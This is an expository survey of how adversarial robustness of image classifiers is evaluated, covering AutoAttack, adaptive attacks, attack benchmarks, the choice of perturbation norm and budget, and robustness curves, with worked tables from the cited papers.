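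AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models tested, all taken from recent papers. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the model's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. A version of AutoAttack for models that make random choices, which averages the gradient over 20 runs, gave a lower accuracy than reported for all nine such models tested.

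### Why the worst result for each image counts

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Write s = 1 if image i survives attack a, and s = 0 if it doesn't. Then the score over N images is

$$\mathrm{RA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a s_{i,a}.$$

Averaging over attacks would replace the minimum with a mean, which is never smaller, so the rule never gives a higher score than averaging would. The table shows both scores, as percentages of all test images, for three CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's tests under an L∞ budget of 8/255. Network 1 uses standard adversarial training, and the other two are defences from later papers.

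| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Average | Worst per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

Network 2 is slightly more robust than network 1 by the average but 17 points less robust by the worst result. Network 3 would average 31% even though two of the attacks succeeded on every image. Averaging also rewards a tester for including useless attacks, since a fifth attack that never succeeds would raise all three averages without changing the last column.

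For network 2, the combined figure is about two points lower than the figure for FAB, the best single attack, because other attacks succeeded on some images where FAB failed.

### Attacks built for one defence

A tester who writes an adaptive attack begins with the defence. They read the paper and the code, guess which component makes standard attacks fail, and design an attack to get around it. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had made the published scores reliable. It hadn't. They got around all thirteen, although several kept some robustness. (Their abstract says that all thirteen had attempted adaptive evaluations, but their case studies describe three whose papers contained no explicit one.)

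One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and rejects the image as adversarial if the logits shift too much. PGD makes the model abnormally confident, and the noise then lowers that confidence sharply. Attacks that minimise the perturbation stop right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The defence detects both kinds of attack, and its claimed detection rate is 71%.

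Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The classifier misclassified every image, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detector caught none. Running PGD for longer would not have achieved this, because a higher loss makes the image easier to detect.

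Another defence looked more robust than it was because its designers' adaptive attack could target the wrong detector, even though they "seemed to have done everything right". The defence has a separate detector for each class, and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class recognises it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, which might not be the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and attacked both the classifier and the detector for that class. This lowered the robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

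None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, and most were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. But no single attack would have worked on all the defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

AutoAttack and the hand-built attacks have been run on some of the same defences, which allows a partial test of this claim. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ budgets of about 8/255. The trained networks may have differed between tests, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

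| Defence | As reported | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 52% | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| ME-Net | 41% | 18% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 53% | 26% | 32% |
| Training loss with fixed class points | 31% | 0% | under 0.5% |

AutoAttack did about as well against two of the defences as experts who had studied their code. One was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it, and the other was the defence with logits near −200. AutoAttack needed its version for randomised models to attack ME-Net.

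K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can make the logits jump. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack did best and FAB broke no images. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, which takes about two million gradients per image. AutoAttack uses roughly 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from computing time rather than from adapting the attack to the defense.

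Thirteen hand-built attacks show that one fixed attack isn't enough, but not that automating the work is impossible. Croce and Hein don't dispute that a fixed attack is insufficient. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and say that it isn't the ultimate attack.

### A front end that AutoAttack misses

Four years later, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed more clearly how far below that minimum a model's true robustness can lie. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, they put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier. They left the classifier unchanged and gave the front end at most one pass of adversarial training, at a very low learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, and the combined model was as accurate as before. It contained no rounding or other steps that would destroy a gradient, and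 it had a skip connection, a shortcut between layers that normally helps gradients flow.

Standard PGD nevertheless almost stopped working. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. They got around it by ignoring the front end when computing the gradient. This works because the front end barely changes the image, so a perturbation that fools the classifier alone usually fools the whole model.

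They also built ensembles of three models and picked one at random for each query. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-18 versions on 500 CIFAR-10 images under an L∞ budget of 8/255. A dash means they didn't run the attack, because standard PGD had already brought the accuracy to about zero.

| Model | No attack | Standard PGD | Square Attack | PGD that ignores the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
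| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three at random, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, and random selection does the reverse. Random selection stops Square Attack because the attack compares scores before and after each change, and a difference may come from a switch between networks rather than from the change. Using both measures stops both attacks. The last model kept 70% accuracy under a combination of Square Attack and AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised models.

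The result was even more extreme when the classifiers behind the front ends had received mild adversarial training. Accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, far above the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time (71.1%), but 18.2% under an attack transferred from the classifiers without the front ends.

RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so this ensemble could not have topped its table. But the problem also affects models that aren't randomised. For a single network with a front end and the same mild adversarial training, AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered the accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%, while Square Attack lowered it to 41% and the transfer attack to 15%. Random selection alone doesn't make AutoAttack fail. Ensembles of three different adversarially trained networks without front ends had accuracies of 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the average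 accuracy of their members under PGD.

Boytsov and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models with front ends stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which allows any image at all. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. AutoAttack would catch this defence if someone added an attack that ignores the front end, but it would still miss a front end that changes images substantially, because the attacker needs a different substitute for that. So even when a defence scores well on AutoAttack, the tester still has to ask which part of it might be making the attack fail, as Tramèr and colleagues did for each defence.

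### Testing the attacks themselves

Papers that introduce a new attack usually include a table showing that it beats older ones. Each paper chooses its own models, code and number of queries, which weakens these comparisons just as it weakens comparisons between defences. Giving every attack the same number of steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because one attack may need two passes through the network per step, while another may also run restarts or search for its own settings.

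*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allows every attack 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A software wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the adversarial example closest to the original image, since some attack programs return the last image they tried rather than the best one.

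The benchmark scores each attack by how small its successful perturbations are. Attacks like PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark runs them ten times to search for the smallest budget that works. It doubles or halves the budget until it has a range that contains the smallest one, then narrows that range. For each image, the reference is the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the pool.

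An attack's results give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a better attack has less area under its curve. The optimality index compares this area with that of the reference:

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

An attack's score is (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*), where A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the reference curve, ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference breaks every image. An attack that breaks nothing up to that budget has a flat curve with area ρε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. For example, if the model's ordinary accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 20, then ρε₀ is 18. If A is 9 and A* is 6, the attack scores (18 − 9)/(18 − 6) = 0.75.

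This is the local optimality of an attack on one model. The benchmark ranks attacks by global optimality, which is the average over all the models and can hide a complete failure on one of them. The table gives local scores, in percent, for three L∞ attacks on three of the five CIFAR-10 models. C&W is an older attack that balances the size of the perturbation against the loss.

| Model | FAB | C&W | Auto-PGD |
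|---|---|---|---|
| Certified defence | 96.6 | 77.0 | 97.8 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.4 | 0.6 | 99.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.6 | 81.4 | 93.2 |
| Average of the three | 65.2 | 53.0 | 96.7 |

FAB is nearly perfect on the second model and useless on the third, while C&W is the reverse. Judged by their average scores, both attacks would look mediocre. With no limit on the perturbation, FAB fooled k-winners-take-all on 99.9% of images, but the adversarial examples it found were very far from the original images, a problem that can't be seen in its success rate.

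Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments in total, but their breakdown adds up to 650. On CIFAR-10, a different attack did best for each norm, with global scores of 98.4% for L0, 93.2% for L1, 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L∞. None reached 100%, so even the best attacks missed some smaller perturbations that others found. This supports combining attacks, as AutoAttack does and as Scionis and colleagues do with minimum-norm attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones removed the effect of the gradient's magnitude.

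### The same attack in different software

Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between programs that are supposed to run the same attack. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely available library, scored only 26%. That version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it uses up its queries before it can try smaller budgets. Extra restarts strengthened the attack on the defence at the start of this section, where queries were unlimited, but under the query limit in this test they made a good attack score poorly.

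On ImageNet the original code itself scored only 36% for L2 and 39% for L∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 96% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the default loss, which is cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. One version of DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, crashed whenever a label equalled the number of classes, and the original code of the boundary-following attack crashed if any image in a batch was still correctly classified after the first stage.

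A tester who runs one of these programs with its default settings may therefore overestimate a model's robustness even after choosing a strong attack. Two papers that report "accuracy under Auto-PGD" may have used quite different attacks.

The benchmark's own figures also need care. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, one library's L2 version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass, so it can't have searched for a perturbation. The formula should give it a score of 0, but the published table lists 66%. The reference is also only as good as the attacks in the pool, and Cinà and colleagues include only gradient-based ones. On k-winners-take-all, Croce and Hein got their best result from Square Attack, which uses no gradient. Auto-PGD's score of 93% on that model means it came close to the best gradient attack in the pool, but the true smallest perturbations may be much smaller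 than the ones it found.

Sheatsley and colleagues also found no universally best attack in a larger pool. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), they split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the rule for taking a step, and recombined them into 576 attacks. An attack's performance depended heavily on the domain of the data, the threat model, and whether the model was robust. AttackBench covers only image classifiers so far, so someone testing a malware detector can't use its ranking to choose an attack.

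## How the result depends on the type of perturbation

Even a perfect attack finds only the kinds of perturbation that the tester allows. A model may withstand every L∞ change of up to 8/255 to an image and still fail when someone turns a few pixels white, rotates the image or adds fog.

### What each budget allows

For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table gives the size of four perturbations under each norm. A step in the table is 1/255.

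| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | L∞ only |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | L1 only |
| One value moves by 60 steps and the rest by 2 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 24 | L2 only |
| 250 values move by 8 steps | 0.031 | 0.50 | 7.8 | All three |

The faint shift in the first row and the white pixel in the second both exceed the L2 limit. The faint shift is also eight times the L1 limit. The white pixel is a quarter of the L1 limit but 32 times the L∞ limit.

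Robustness to one type of perturbation always gives some robustness to the others. No single value can change by more than a perturbation's L2 length or L1 size, so a model that withstands every L∞ change of 0.031 also withstands every L2 or L1 change of 0.031. But that is only a sixteenth of the L2 budget and about 1/380 of the L1 budget. A model that withstands the full L2 budget also withstands L∞ changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about two steps, and one that withstands the full L1 budget also withstands L∞ changes of just under one step. Whether robustness carries over beyond these limits depends on the model.

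### Two classifiers with opposite weaknesses

Suppose two classifiers predict whether a CIFAR-10 picture was taken during the day. Classifier P uses a single colour value and outputs "day" if it is above 0.2. Classifier Q uses the mean of all 3,072 values and outputs "day" if it is above 0.50. In one picture, P's value is 0.8 and the mean is 0.52, so both output "day". The table shows how far the picture is from each decision boundary.

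| | L∞ distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifier Q | 0.02 | 1.11 | 61 |
| Budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |

P is robust to L∞ and L2 attacks but not to L1 attacks, which can apply the whole perturbation budget to the one value P depends on. Q is robust to L1 and L2 attacks, but an L∞ attack can change the mean by 0.02 by darkening every value by that amount.

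Both are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum w·x + b with zero. The distance to the boundary of such a classifier is

$$\text{dist}_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The L∞ distance therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is large when many inputs each count a little, while the L1 distance depends on the largest absolute weight. Neural networks are often close to linear in a small region around an image, so the same problem can occur in networks that rely on a few strong features or on many weak ones.

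### When no classifier can withstand both

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data, no classifier can combine the strengths of P and Q. In the paper's example, each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

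With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. One weak feature is barely correlated with the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can move the mean to −200y and reduce the accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sum by at most 2, but can flip the first feature between +1 and −1.

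Under these two budgets, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 1/2 across the two attacks, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The L∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of inputs labelled +1 by 2η, and the L1 attacker can flip the first feature of inputs labelled −1. Both groups of altered inputs then have the same distribution, with the first feature equal to +1 with probability p₀ and the weak features having a mean of −η. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so if it correctly labels 80% of one, it mislabels 80% of the other.

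The result extends to other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1, but it doesn't cover L2, because L2 pairs with itself. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can move the strong feature to one of N places. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction allow 49 places. A classifier that uses the strong feature fails when the attacker hides that feature among the others, and one that ignores those places must rely on the weak features. The lower bound on the average error approaches 1/2 as N grows.

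The data in these proofs are far simpler than photographs, and each attacker can change the input enough to completely reverse one kind of feature. The theorems show that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but they don't show that one exists for CIFAR-10.

### What happens in trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, L1 perturbations of about 7.8, or both. They tested each network on 1,000 images and measured union accuracy, the share of images on which no attack under either norm succeeded.

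The network trained against L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but a union accuracy of 16.4%. The network trained against L1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks and a union accuracy of 53.1%. A test using only L∞ attacks would therefore rank the first network 18 points higher, even though its union accuracy is 37 points lower.

Training against both norms did better than training against either alone. Averaging the losses from the two attacks on each training image gave a union accuracy of 59.4%, and using only the higher loss gave 61.1%. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any one norm, so without a trade-off it would have been at most 66.2%, the L1 accuracy of the network trained only against L1. The better version fell about five points short of that, a much smaller loss than the theorem's extreme case would suggest.

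Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels produced a larger mismatch. The L∞-trained network had 8.7% accuracy against the union of these changes and L∞ noise, and a network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Joint training reached 65.7% against the union, where the attacker chooses one type of perturbation for each image. When the attacker split the budget, combining a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Splitting the budget between L∞ and L1 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

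Changing the norm can also expose gradient masking that tests under another norm miss. Most pixels in MNIST digit images are black, and the L∞-trained network learned to ignore any value below a threshold near the L∞ budget. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a black pixel well above that threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient attack leaves it unchanged. A network trained on gradient attacks under all three norms learned the same thresholding. It seemed robust to L1 and L2 attacks until Tramèr and Boneh used gradient-free attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 52%.

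Testing with the L1 norm is also difficult because the standard form of PGD changes only one colour value per step, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A tester who uses it may wrongly conclude that a model resists L1 perturbations when the attack was just too slow. Tramèr and Boneh wrote an attack that changes many values per step.

### Warping, JPEG and a range of sizes

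Tramèr and Boneh tested each perturbation type at a single size. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested five types at six or seven sizes each, 32 attacks in total. They used 100 classes of ImageNet and trained ResNet-50, a common image network, against each type at a range of sizes.

Three of the types were L∞, L2 and L1. The fourth converts the image into the frequency components that JPEG files use, and limits the largest change to any component. The fifth, elastic deformation, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The attacker chooses a displacement for every pixel, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and limits their size. Even a small warp can produce a large L2 distance, because pixels along an edge take on their neighbours' colours.

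Training against large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy against them but reduced accuracy against all the other types of perturbation. Kang and colleagues weren't confident that their elastic attack found the worst deformations, so the networks may be less robust to these deformations than measured.

L2 training transferred better than L∞ training. Networks trained against L2 did slightly worse under L∞ attacks but better under every other type. Kang and colleagues found this across the whole range of perturbation sizes at which L∞ training was useful. They also showed that a deliberately uneven selection of sizes could make the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. Robustness curves, which show accuracy at every size, make such a selection easier to spot.

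### Attacks left out of training

If testers publish a new set of perturbation types, designers can train on those too, and the test then measures only how well the training worked. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which lets designers train on L∞ or L2 perturbations but not on the attacks used in the test. The version described here uses six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with striped patches.

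The weather attacks tune fog and snow to mislead the model. The fog attack adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that draws cloudy textures, and the snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. The snow became lighter during this search, yet it fooled classifiers more effectively than heavy random snow.

A score for each type, called UAR, compares the model with networks trained specially against that type. If Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy at size ε and ATA(ε) is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that type achieved, then

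$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(\varepsilon_k)}.$$

For example, if the model's six accuracies add up to 240 percentage points and the specialists' add up to 400, its UAR is 60. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six held-out types. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with the perturbation sizes used in training given on the 0–255 scale.

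| Training | Ordinary accuracy | UAR under L∞ | mUAR, six held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, size 16, and L2, size 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the L∞ training size from 8 to 32 raised the L∞ score by 5.5 points but lowered the held-out score by 10.4 points. A tester who used only L∞ would call the change an improvement. The L2-trained network had a lower L∞ score than three of the four L∞-trained networks but a higher mUAR than all of them. Training against L2 and L∞ together took twice as much computation as L2 training and added only 0.2 points to the mUAR.

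Even L∞ training at size 32 gave the network more than twice the mUAR of an undefended one, so robustness carries over to some extent. But the specialists all had UARs above 80 on the types they were trained against, while joint training averaged only 50.9 on types left out of training.

Some training methods that use no adversarial examples also improved robustness. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of edited images, raised another ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy. The network's L∞ score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so an L∞ test would miss most of the benefit.

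### Average and worst-case rankings

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types were L1, L2 and L∞ noise, two kinds of JPEG perturbation, two kinds of spatial distortion, colour shifts, and changes limited by LPIPS. LPIPS measures how much an image's features change inside a trained network, and matches human judgements of similarity better than the L1, L2 and L∞ norms do.

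For each attack at each strength, Dai and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by that of a small network, ResNet-18, trained on exactly that perturbation. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50% if the ResNet-18 has 60% accuracy. This competitiveness ratio prevents an attack that no model can resist from dominating the result, as can happen with union accuracy. They then ranked the models by their average score and by their lowest score.

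The best average score was 67.76, from a model trained under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since no specialist can have more than 100% accuracy, the model with that score was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

The three models that led the worst-case ranking came fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and they had the lowest ordinary accuracies of all 16 models. Two were trained on LPIPS perturbations, and the third was trained without adversarial examples. Ranking models by their average score instead of their worst-case score therefore changes which defence looks best, even when all the models are tested against the same attacks.

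The worst-case ranking is fragile, however. All 16 scores lie between 0 and 3.30, and the top two are 3.30 and 3.04. If the specialist's accuracy were 60%, that difference would amount to about 16 of the 10,000 test images. The minimum also includes perturbations much stronger than the usual budgets allow, such as L∞ changes of up to 25 steps. The low scores are good evidence that every model has a serious weakness within the range tested, but they only weakly indicate which of the leading models is better.

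Spatial distortions were the hardest for these models. The best average score over the 20 strengths of elastic deformation was 38.48, from an L∞-trained model that ranked seventh overall. The best score for the other spatial attack was 50.35. This fits the earlier result that training against colour changes gives limited protection against attacks that move pixels.

Improvements under one norm don't always generalise to other types of perturbation. In separate experiments with LPIPS training, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. A million extra synthetic training images raised the average and left the worst case about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although larger networks often do better when tested with the norm they were trained on.

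*Auto-ART* reports a similar gap for ten more recent models from RobustBench. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The size of such a gap depends on the budgets chosen for the other norms.

### Can a tester leave some attacks out?

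Running 180 attacks takes a lot of computation, so it would help to find groups of similar attacks and run only one from each. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) looked for such groups in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They ran 12 attacks in various configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two classifiers, producing 22,200 altered images for each classifier. They measured the perturbations with the four norms and eight measures of image quality, then checked which images got past two detectors of adversarial examples.

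Puccetti and colleagues found that attacks with similar perturbation measurements didn't reliably have similar success rates or chances of detection. In one example, both detectors caught a PGD image with an L2 distance of 2.25 from its original and an L1 distance of 116.5, but neither caught an image from the single-step version of the attack, with distances of 1.66 and 91.9. Both attacks changed all 3,072 values. One pair of images is weak evidence, but they found no grouping of attacks that held across the data, and they argue against testing with fewer attacks.

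The sample is small, and a different measure might sort perturbations into useful groups. Until someone finds such a measure, testing with one perturbation can't replace testing with another, even if the two are similar in size under every norm.

### Training against several norms

Since 2019, researchers have tried to reduce the trade-offs in training a network to resist perturbations under several norms at once. Multi steepest descent computes an L1, an L2 and an L∞ update at each step of the attack during training, and uses the one that raises the loss most. A single network still has to resist all three types of perturbation, and improving its robustness under one norm can reduce its robustness under another.

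Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, instead let different parts of a network specialise. They train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, then find a curved path between their parameters along which the networks remain usable. Networks near each end are most robust to the norm used to train that end, while L2 robustness peaks in between. Zhang and Wang take a few layers from selected points on the path and add a router that chooses one version of each layer for each input. They exclude points that are very weak against even one norm, because an attacker might make the router choose the wrong version.

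On CIFAR-100, the resulting network reached a union accuracy of 18.23% under the usual three budgets, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75, it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

The gains are modest, and on CIFAR-100 more than four fifths of the images still fail under at least one norm. The accuracies come from AutoAttack. Choosing one specialist is a discrete step that can interfere with gradients, so an attack written for the router would give more confidence in a gain of two points.

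"Union accuracy" figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers define the term the same way. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. By that definition, a model with 50% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 70% under L2 attacks would have a union robustness of 60%, although it can classify at most 50% of the images correctly under both attacks.

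The choice of budgets can also make one of the norms redundant. *S2O* (2026) uses the stricter definition and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The first set is 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Changing all 3,072 input values by 2/255 gives an L2 length of only 0.43, so the L2 budget already allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget does, and a perfect L2 attack would make the L∞ test unnecessary. The second set, with 8/255 for L∞ and 1.5 for L2, doesn't have this problem, because a full L∞ perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget.

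### Should a defence answer for attacks it never claimed to stop?

Someone who designs a defence against L∞ perturbations may reasonably object to a test under L1, because changing the norm departs from the stated threat model just as exceeding the budget does. If the designer claims 71% accuracy under L∞ perturbations of 4/255, a union accuracy of 16.4% doesn't make that claim false.

The trade-off strengthens the objection. If no model can withstand two types of perturbation, failing under one of them isn't a design fault. Joint training also has drawbacks, so a designer who knows that attackers can make only one type of change may be right to train on that type alone.

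The objection fails when the designer claims more than the test covered. In the ImageNet-UA results, L∞ training at size 16 gave the highest L∞ score in the table but scored 13 points lower than L2 training on the held-out types. The L∞-trained model could accurately be called "the most robust model under L∞", but not "the most robust model". A ranking across perturbation types needs a stated set of attacks and a reason for using the average or the minimum score.

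In practice, a designer usually can't choose the attacker's threat model. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers altering their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. Advertisers don't have to keep their changes within an L∞ budget. A claim that an ad blocker is robust in use therefore needs tests on types of change that its designers didn't train on. Failure on one such type can refute the claim, but success on six is evidence only about changes that resemble those six.

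## How the result depends on the size of the perturbation

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The same attack on the same models could produce a different ranking if the limit were 4/255 or 16/255. Some models resist nearly all small perturbations but fail on most images when the perturbations are slightly larger, while others start failing at smaller perturbations but lose accuracy slowly as the size increases.

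### Two models that change places

Suppose a perfect attack finds the smallest L∞ perturbation that makes a model misclassify an image, and we run it on two models with the same ten images. The table gives the sizes of these perturbations in steps of 1/255. A zero means that the model misclassifies the original image.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
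| Model A | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. If d(x) is the distance for image x, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

| Budget, in steps | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
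| Model B | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

A leads by 30 points at 8 steps, the two are level at 9, and B leads from 10 steps on, reaching a 50-point lead at 12. Both rankings are correct for their budgets, so the choice of budget determines which of the two ranks higher.

### Earlier work on robustness curves

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches 0%, mainly because the plot helps to expose faulty attacks. Later in 2019, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve formally and proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single budget. (They plot the error rate, so their curves rise.)

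Changing the norm can change the shape of a robustness curve if the decision boundary is curved. For a linear classifier, it only stretches the curve along the budget axis. For example, points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic decision boundary all fail at the same budget under L2, but at several different budgets under L1 and L∞. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used robustness curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks.

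Most papers on defences still reported results for only one perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked 22 papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve did this, five reported results for a few budgets, and five covered a full range.

Risse and colleagues then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attacks. The KW method trains a network with a loss derived from a robustness proof. The two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images. One of them also uses adversarial training, and the other applies to the L1 and L∞ norms at once. The table shows each network's robust accuracy.

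| Budget | No defence | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for L1 and L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The network with plain adversarial training ranks first of the four defended networks at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three perturbation sizes are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings, so a stronger attack might reverse the one-point gap in the last row, but it is less likely to reverse the 19-point gap between adversarial training and KW.

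The robustness curves of two models can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two models such that the first model is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Their proof puts the two models' decision boundaries far apart on a line, so each data point is close to only one of them.

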